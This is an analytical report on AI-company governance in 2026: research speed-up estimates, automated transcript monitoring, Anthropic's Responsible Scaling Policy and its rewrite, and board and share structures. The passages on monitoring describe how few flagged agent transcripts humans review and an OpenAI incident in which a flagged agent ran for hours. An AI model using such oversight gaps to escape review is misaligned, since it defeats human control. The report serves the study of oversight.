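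Longer tasks solve only part of the problem. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. A company deciding how much research to hand over to a model also needs to know whether the model can choose a good research direction, which may take months to confirm.

### How forecasts have done

The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Kokotajlo moved his forecast later, then earlier again. In November 2026 he wrote that the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, would be "happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

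Most of the other forecasting errors on record were underestimates. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, predicted in January that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20% chance that it would exceed 40 hours. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. A month later, the estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called her forecast much too conservative, though she did not take the 12-hour figure literally because the interval around it was wide.

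A narrower forecast, of how long a task models could do without first writing out their reasoning, failed even faster. Using data up to April 2026, researchers expected the figure to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 by the end of the decade. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, probably manages 15 to 40 minutes, according to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*. The paper's wider range starts at eight minutes, which is still above the forecast for 2028.

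These examples are not a fair sample, because forecasters have more reason to write about a surprising miss than an unremarkable success. They also concern performance on tests, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that records of how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI show much shorter horizons on real research. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend implied. He says little about Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

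Naam and the forecasters could both be right. Forecasters may have underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests and overestimated how much that improvement would help with ordinary work. An executive who uses a benchmark to predict both danger and revenue could then overestimate one and underestimate the other.

### What a wrong forecast costs

Suppose a company's best model can handle 12-hour tasks, and the company wants new safeguards in place before it has a model that can handle 100-hour tasks. The safeguards take a year to build. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every seven months, the company will have a 100-hour model in about 21 months, so it can wait nine months before starting on the safeguards. But if it waits and the doubling time turns out to be four months, the model will arrive after about 12 months, and the company will have to either use it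 without the safeguards or hold it back for nine months.

If the company instead prepares for the fast trend and progress turns out to be slow, its safeguards are ready nine months early. It has spent money on them sooner than it needed to, but this is usually a less serious mistake than having them late.

With compute, by contrast, overestimating growth can do more damage than underestimating it. In the earlier example, a company that bought enough for 30-fold growth and got 3-fold growth lost 25.5, while one that bought for 3-fold growth and got 30-fold missed out on 13.5. A company can therefore reasonably prepare its safeguards for fast progress and buy compute for slower growth in demand, although Anthropic has also suffered from underestimating demand. Directors should be more suspicious when executives do the reverse, citing the fast trend to justify a large compute order and the slow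 one to postpone spending on safety.

### What companies count inside

Anthropic uses its own models to rate its research tasks on a six-level scale, from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the fourth level, "AI collaborates", agents do large parts of a task under close human direction. At the fifth, "AI leads", they complete most of the task from a general request, while people supervise, correct and approve the results. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above the "collaborates" level, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any category that Anthropic measured.

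OpenAI counts effort instead. As of November, its research organisation used 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Agents might spend several of those days on experiments that no person would have bothered to run, or on repeating one another's mistakes, so the ratio doesn't mean each researcher had the equivalent of 5.7 extra colleagues. The two companies' figures can't be converted into each other.

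Nor does either figure give the speed of research directly. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

If the 26% of the work that Claude leads took no time at all, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from work that people still lead with Claude's help. This assumes that the 26% is a share of the time people would have needed, which may not be how Anthropic counts it.

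The same formula explains how staff can feel far more productive than their company is. The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that in October, Anthropic employees using its best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was about double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. A 12-fold gain on 55% of the work would only double the company's overall pace.

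The 12-fold figure is doubtful anyway. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that it came from informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very weak evidence. METR's May 2026 review had already criticised an Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, wording and coarse questions. People struggle to answer such questions accurately because they have to imagine doing the same work without tools they now use all day.

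Counts of code avoid that problem but introduce others. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's finding that its engineers merged eight times as much code as before. In every model he tried, that increase implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. But he assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his approach, and nobody else checked the mathematics.

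Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement. It took 129 moments at which a researcher had made an unhelpful choice and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged which suggestion was better. Anthropic reports that the best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The comparison tracks progress between models, but it cannot show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly.

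### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company plans by then to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. It therefore matters whether the speed-up is slightly below or slightly above twofold.

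In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling.

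| Source, 2026 | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Below 2 |
| Anthropic's private version, August | Just below 2, possibly above |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | About 1.7 |
| METR's assessment, November | 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8 |

The last figure comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and saw the scores of unreleased models. They compared growth before and after October 2025 on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

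Anthropic's executives could see evidence of a change in the trend before their customers, regulators or most forecasters could, because they had access to unreleased models. Adding the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos had been a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed.

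METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is imprecise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that different ways of analysing the data gave speedups of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than others. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary year look fast. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the improvement in research as a whole.

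METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. At 1.3, a company would make what used to be a year's progress in about nine months, and a board that meets quarterly might hold three meetings in that time. At 3, the same progress would take four months, and the board might meet only once.

Uncertainty in the figure also makes the threshold hard to apply. If the estimate is 1.9 and the upper end of the range is 2.8, the true figure has roughly a 40% chance of already being above two, assuming that errors follow a bell curve on a log scale. A company that waited until it was sure would act well after the figure had probably crossed the threshold.

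METR thinks the August public report understated the acceleration, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then shifted its position, saying in a 2 November stock-market filing cited by Pistillo and colleagues that it might soon meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Three days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised the company's own analysis within weeks.

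McCandlish argued that publishing the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report could help rivals go faster. That is a real drawback of openness, but without the evidence, outsiders cannot judge whether METR's 80% figure is a careful estimate or little more than a guess.

### Work, review and decisions pass to agents

The same agents that speed up research also produce much of the information leaders use to oversee it. According to Pistillo and colleagues, companies have handed agents most of the work, much of the reviewing and little of the decision-making. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged in November, compared with more than 80% in May.

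People read very little of what the agents do. Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week as possibly harmful, and staff review about 50 of them, or roughly one in every one to two million of all transcripts. OpenAI's figures imply that between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 of its internal coding sessions went to a person for review. Anthropic's figures apply only to its most-used internal platform. Both companies' figures cover dedicated safety review, but engineers also read some of the code and results that agents give them.

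A small sample can be informative if people choose it well. If 50 flags were a random sample and none revealed a serious problem, up to about 6% of all flags could still be serious, which would be 6,000 a week. In practice, AI systems filter and summarise the flags first, so the 50 are presumably more worrying than average, but leaders depend on the filter to pick the right ones. Anthropic has said it did not extensively test the summaries or the human review that follows.

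Companies can also be slow to act on a warning. In an incident at OpenAI in September, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company did not stop the run for another two and a half hours. Nearly 90% of the delay came after the review began. A better monitor would therefore have saved little time, but giving the reviewer clear authority to stop the run might have saved more.

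Companies have a strong incentive to eliminate delays by taking people out of the process. Claude sessions at Anthropic spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, so they could finish in about a fifth of the time if they never had to wait. As agents get faster, each human approval holds up more work, and a company will find it harder to keep a check that its rivals have dropped.

People still make the go/no-go decisions and set the broad research directions, but agents have begun to make some of the smaller choices that shape them. In an Anthropic project published in April, agents worked on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They designed every experiment and closed 97% of the performance gap between the two models, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer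 cleanly to full-scale models.

A company-wide average doesn't show whether Claude leads some lines of research entirely. Claude could lead 26% of the work by leading a small share of the tasks in every line of research, or all of the tasks in a few. The second case would concern a safety committee more, because a flawed assumption could pass from design to conclusion without a person examining it. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to separately report any line of research that AI leads entirely.

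A chief executive deciding whether to approve a training run may therefore receive a recommendation based on experiments that agents ran, results that agents summarised and warnings that agents filtered. If a serious problem has a 90% chance of getting through each of those three steps, it has a 73% chance of reaching the executive. A separate route, such as a researcher who reads raw transcripts and reports directly to the safety committee, would raise that chance to about 86% even if it caught only half of such problems, as long as its errors were independent of the others.

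Pistillo and colleagues suggest testing the human reviewers as well. American airport security staff regularly see fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens, which lets managers measure how many the staff miss. An AI company could similarly add deliberately flawed proposals to those awaiting approval and count how many its executives reject. Outside researchers have tested automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI in a similar way, but neither company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

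## Published safety frameworks: decisions fixed in advance

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs within a few months. In all, eleven companies besides Anthropic have adopted similar documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI governance research institute.

### Why a company would bind itself

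If a model can't launch without a certain protection, the people who want to launch it have a reason to get that protection finished. Anthropic (2026) gives its own policy as an example. The policy required stronger safeguards for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, so the company developed classifiers, separate AI systems that screen questions and answers for dangerous content. It activated the full set of safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic is judging its own policy, though, and it might have built the classifiers anyway.

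A public promise can also put pressure on rivals. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He claims that after a few such conversations, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

But a promise influences a rival's launch decision only if breaking it would do the company enough harm. In the earlier example of two companies with untested models, each can expect 7.5 if both wait for the safety test and 4.5 if both launch immediately. A company that waits while its rival launches can expect only 2.5, so it would gain 2 by breaking a promise to wait and launching too. If the harm from lost trust, resignations or fines would exceed 2, the company will keep its promise and the rival can rely on it. If the harm would be less than 2, both may launch untested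 models. The drawback of a strong promise is that the company can expect only 2.5 if its rival launches anyway.

### One threshold from test to publication

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds. The most important one for the company's own strategy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. A model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost would cross this threshold, as would a "dramatic acceleration" of progress.

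Anthropic means by this that AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without AI's help, or that it expects them to. The pace must also be double the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

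Doubling the pace is a demanding condition because progress compounds. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its methods each year, for a combined 9-fold gain. A developer at double the pace would make two years of progress in one, which is an 81-fold gain rather than an 18-fold one.

The July revision clarified that Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI only kept progress from slowing. Suppose progress would have slowed to 3-fold a year without AI, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. AI has then doubled the pace, since 9-fold progress would otherwise take two years, but the company is moving no faster than before. Anthropic made the change a week before 15 July, the date at which its August risk report assessed its models.

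No single test can show whether the threshold has been crossed, so Anthropic has to weigh trends, and the result in 2026 was close. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company's mid-July models had not crossed it, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author. On 9 November Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had not crossed the threshold, but called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in an amended prospectus, it announced that it had determined that the threshold had been met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

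Relying on expectations is sensible here, because a benchmark trend appears only after the research that caused it. But outsiders can check an observed trend more easily than a forecast, and METR could not publish Anthropic's forecasts for future models because Anthropic had redacted them. A company issuing a prospectus also has legal reasons to warn of a risk early.

Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to keep records of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and internal testing that is better at breaking its safeguards than outside bounty hunters are. It recommends much more for the industry, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers and controls that even a chief executive would find hard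 to get around. Anthropic does not promise to meet those standards on its own.

Anthropic's experts write the risk report and their colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release can go ahead. The policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them.

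The board and the trust that elects most of its directors normally see the report only after this decision. Both must approve the decision if the case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the danger that Anthropic's models add to what rivals' models already pose. This safeguard is important because the argument from marginal risk is easy to misuse. If five companies have equally capable models and a criminal needs only one, each company can truthfully claim that withdrawing its own model would make no difference, even though the five together create all of the danger.

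Employees have no formal appeal against a decision they think is wrong, but they can report a breach of the policy, anonymously if they wish. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. The board gets quarterly updates on alleged breaches, and at least one director must receive any complaint about the Responsible Scaling Officer. The trust can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers.

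Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and must disclose each redaction. A report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so a full report might not cover a model until seven months after staff start using it. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it would more than triple in that time. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis within 30 days if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but the company makes that determination itself.

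An outside review is required when a report covers a model that has crossed the research threshold and redactions hide information readers need. It is unclear whether the November announcement triggers this rule, because Anthropic based the announcement on the company's overall pace rather than on a particular model. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

### Who decides at three companies

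The other two frameworks assign the same decisions differently. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries describe versions from 2025, so they may not match the rules in force at the end of 2026.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or someone he designates | Company governance bodies, with no named officer |
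| Who advises | Internal experts, and usually trusted outsiders | Safety Advisory Group of internal specialists | Staff who prepare the safety case |
| What the board can do | Must approve if marginal risk is a major argument; otherwise receives the decision | Can review and reverse decisions | No stated power |
| When the company reassesses risk | Every three to six months, and sooner for much riskier models | Before major releases and after significant changes | Before a new model's first release, and again after a material gain in capability |
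| How the rules change | Chief executive and officer propose; board approves after consulting the trust | Advisory group recommends; company leadership decides | The company revises them itself |

OpenAI's board has the clearest power to overrule management, but it can use that power only if it learns of a decision in time, particularly when the company is about to publish a model's weights. Anthropic's requirement for a second signature, from the Responsible Scaling Officer, is useful only if the officer can refuse without fear of losing the job. The officer is an employee whom the chief executive presumably outranks.

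The companies also differ in what triggers a new assessment. Assessments on a fixed schedule can catch dangers that build up gradually, such as wider internal use of an existing model. Assessments tied to releases cover a new model at once but may miss those gradual changes. Anthropic uses both triggers, but the one for new models applies only to those it judges significantly riskier.

### Twelve frameworks scored

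*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scores twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs that process. For each company on each criterion, the researchers recorded a score, the passages that supported it and their reasoning.

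They looked, for example, for pairs of thresholds. A company should name a measurable sign of danger and say how strong its safeguards must be once that sign appears. One such pair would be "If a model gives useful help with half of our weapons questions, our filters must block 99% of such requests." A promise like "We will apply appropriate safeguards to dangerous models" would not qualify, because nobody could later prove that the company had broken it.

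Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

Companies did better at describing go/no-go protocols than at naming who owns each risk. That gap weakens the protocols, because a protocol starts only when somebody raises the alarm, and a risk without an owner may have nobody watching it. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and did not make clear who had the final say or a veto. Only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

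The low scores depend partly on the standard used. Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the assessment, also led the work that proposed the standard, and different weights would produce different scores. Nuclear operators also had decades to write their procedures. The gap between companies is harder to excuse, because a practice one developer has adopted is presumably feasible for others. On governance, the median score was 20%, while a company that combined the best practices from across the group would score 75%.

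Stelling and colleagues scored what companies wrote, and acknowledge that this may differ from what the companies do. For example, Anthropic (2026) lists several lapses that it found in 2024, on the page where it tracks changes to its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other tests, so those tests may have underestimated its models. Anthropic considered the added risk minimal. Someone who read only the policy could not have learned of these lapses. A company may also follow good procedures that it has never published.

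### How Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause

Two months after the assessment, Anthropic replaced the document that had earned the top score. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the old framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" until adequate safeguards were in place.

The commitment set out AI Safety Levels, each a set of required protections. A model that reached a given capability needed the protections of the next level. Anthropic described the second and third levels in detail. It left the fourth and higher levels, which were meant for the most dangerous models, largely undefined, hoping to fill them in as it learned more.

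On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective judgement than the company would like. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February.

Anthropic attributes the rewrite partly to this ambiguity. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments and rivals clear evidence they needed to act. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to prove that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but those results were also ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

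Anthropic also says that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had become more interested in growth and competition. It adds that one company might be unable to build some of the protections for higher levels, and cites RAND's view that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels so loosely that it would easily meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

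Its final argument is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic sets out its own plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. The deadline was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October. Anthropic can make a goal easier, but it promises to try not to do so merely because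 it is about to miss the goal.

Periodic risk reports partly replaced the pledge. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped the company's tests. If it had, the report considers Anthropic's safeguards only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. This is more informative than a bare statement that the model passed. But the new policy mainly requires Anthropic to explain its decision to go ahead, while the old one required adequate safeguards first.

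Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have strong safety measures. It will then delay as needed to match those measures.

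Neither situation is likely to arise soon. Because rivals are so close and their best models are hidden, Anthropic would struggle to get clear evidence that it was far ahead, or strong evidence that every rival was careful. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and it remains free to do so.

### A rule that its author can rewrite

Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he relays a similar charge from the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who objects that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei replied to Calvin with a list of costly choices the company had made, including delaying Mythos. These choices are evidence that Anthropic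 will sometimes give up money for safety, but making them case by case does not commit the company to doing so in future.

An Anthropic employee, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, answers that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee concedes that readers could easily get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not later change course. That impression was reasonable, because the policy opened by describing itself as a public commitment and left the qualifications for later.

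GovAI thinks honesty about a company's constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, but that whether the change does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic implements it and how other companies react. An unrealistic promise can mislead regulators into thinking that a danger is under control. Still, Anthropic dropped the pledge before competition had forced it to choose between honouring it and keeping up with other companies, so nobody can now find out whether it would have paused.

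The policy's history partly supports the critics. Anthropic issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the final five months. After it missed the three-month testing deadline by three days in 2024, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. In May 2025, the month it activated its third level of protection, it narrowed the range of insiders that level had to defend against. It argued that the insiders it excluded had little effect on the risks in question. Other changes made the policy stricter, such as the April 2026 revision that let the trust demand outside reviews.

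Each change needs the board's approval, and Anthropic must publish the new text, with a record of the differences, by the day it takes effect. These steps make it hard to weaken a rule unnoticed, but weakening one has little consequence for the company unless directors refuse, staff leave or customers object. A waiting period between publishing a weaker rule and applying it would give people time to respond, and would also stop the company from changing a rule to suit a launch the following week.

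Anthropic also takes precautions that are not in version 3.4 of the policy, such as waiting 14 days before a new model helps to improve the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company could shorten or end its own wait without asking the board to amend the policy. However, Anthropic was considering revising the policy again to preserve human control over the development of its models, UA.News reported in *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying TechCrunch.

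Outside enforcement would make a promise harder to abandon. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that also covers internal use, and lets the state fine them up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for a company like Anthropic, which spends $1 million on compute about every half hour at the rate Tom's Hardware estimated for the first half of 2026. In the European Union, developers can comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice that obliges them to give regulators such a framework. Anthropic uses a separate compliance document for these laws, and Calvin criticises that document for containing no binding rules on internal deployment.

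## Prospectuses, charters and court records: who has the power to decide

A company's directors can approve a weaker safety framework, so it matters who chooses them. Charters and prospectuses specify this in terms a court would enforce. They are less informative about what happens when staff and business partners refuse to accept a decision, which is how OpenAI's board lost control in November 2023.

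### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares, only one of which the public could buy.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share in profits |
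|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and staff | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

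General votes include shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. A company, Founder LLC, votes the single Class F share. Its members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote, so any four can normally direct the share's 50.1% of the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a summary of the final prospectus.

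Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that if the founders cannot agree, the Class F share votes in the same proportions as the Class A shares, which leaves the outcome to the Class A holders. Seven people voting yes or no could tie only if someone left or abstained.

The founders also own about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, according to figures in Financial Express. That is roughly an eighth of the company, so they control more than 55% of general votes when they all vote the same way. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but this would barely affect their power because the Class F share's voting weight does not depend on how much they own.

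The Class F share starts to expire once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days. Libnanews reports that Anthropic takes the share back without payment after another 450 days, so the whole process lasts about a year and a half. Class A holders then elect the three general directors, while the trust keeps its four. KSL reports that the board would also split into three groups serving three-year terms, so that an outsider could not replace all the directors at one election.

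### The trust and who can override it

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their successors. The trust had four trustees in late October 2026. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke once headed the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. None of the four is known mainly for AI research, so on a technical question they would depend on advisers, some of whom might work for Anthropic.

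*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, reports that Anthropic's trust can stop company decisions. If so, it probably acts through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong writer's reading of the charter, found that Anthropic had to tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This notice gives the trust's directors time to object.

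Others can overrule the trust, but accounts differ on who, partly because the rules have changed. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the trust's designers made a large majority of stockholders the check on the trustees, and that the required majority was to grow over time. In June, Fortune (2026) still described this as a power for investors to end the trust. In October, loops found no such power in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

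Mowshowitz concludes from the listed company's prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees' new Class E shares presumably exist partly for this purpose. The prospectus cover mentions only "certain limited matters", without saying how large a majority the founders and employees need or whether they can replace directors, trustees or the trust itself. The trust's independence depends on those terms. If half the employees were enough, a popular chief executive could probably defeat the trust whenever it opposed him, whereas a 95% threshold would restrict the override to cases where the trust had gone badly wrong.

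### How someone could replace Anthropic's chief executive

The trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. A company's board ordinarily appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so a majority of the seven directors would have to vote him out. The trust's four directors could do this if they all agreed.

If the directors elected by the trustees won't vote to dismiss Amodei, the trustees can replace them with directors who will. In principle, the trust could therefore dismiss him without the support of any founder, unless the founders and employees overrode it first.

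Even with their 50.1%, the founders cannot replace the chief executive on their own. If four of them wanted to, they could use the Class F share to elect all three general directors, but they would still need at least one of the trust's directors for a majority on the seven-member board. Even if all the outside investors agreed, they could elect the three general directors only if the founders were deadlocked, and they too would need the vote of a trust director.

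By 7 October the trustees had filled only three of the trust's four board seats, giving up the majority that the fourth would have given them. The board had six members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investors' representative Yasmin Razavi, and the trust's Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan. If the board had split evenly on an ordinary question, Dario Amodei would have had the casting vote. He would not have had it on any question where he had a conflict of interest, which presumably includes his own dismissal. But a tied motion normally fails, so if he could still vote as a director, the trust's three directors could not have removed him without the vote of one of the others.

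Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company because the trust elects most of the board. Controlled companies don't need an independent committee to nominate directors, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, who chairs the board, on its nominating committee. She therefore helps choose some of the directors who would judge the chief executive, her brother, though the trust has the final say on the four it elects.

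Shareholders can also sue. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance investors' returns against its public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Delaware law lets shareholders of a listed company enforce that duty if together they hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offer price of $83, about 24,000 shares would have been enough. Someone harmed by an AI model who owns no shares can't bring such a suit, and a court is unlikely to rule before a disputed launch.

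### Four other companies

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could remove the person in charge |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI's board, or the foundation by replacing that board |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61% of the votes | The board, though Zuckerberg could then replace it |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where the two founders hold just over half of the votes | Alphabet's management |
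| xAI | Elon Musk, with about 85% of SpaceX's votes before its listing | Nobody without Musk's consent |

OpenAI has had its current structure since October 2025, when the attorneys general of Delaware and California let it turn its business into a public benefit corporation. The OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. OpenAI has sold more shares since then, so both stakes are probably smaller now. The foundation's control depends on its right to appoint and remove the company's directors, which it keeps even if its stake shrinks.

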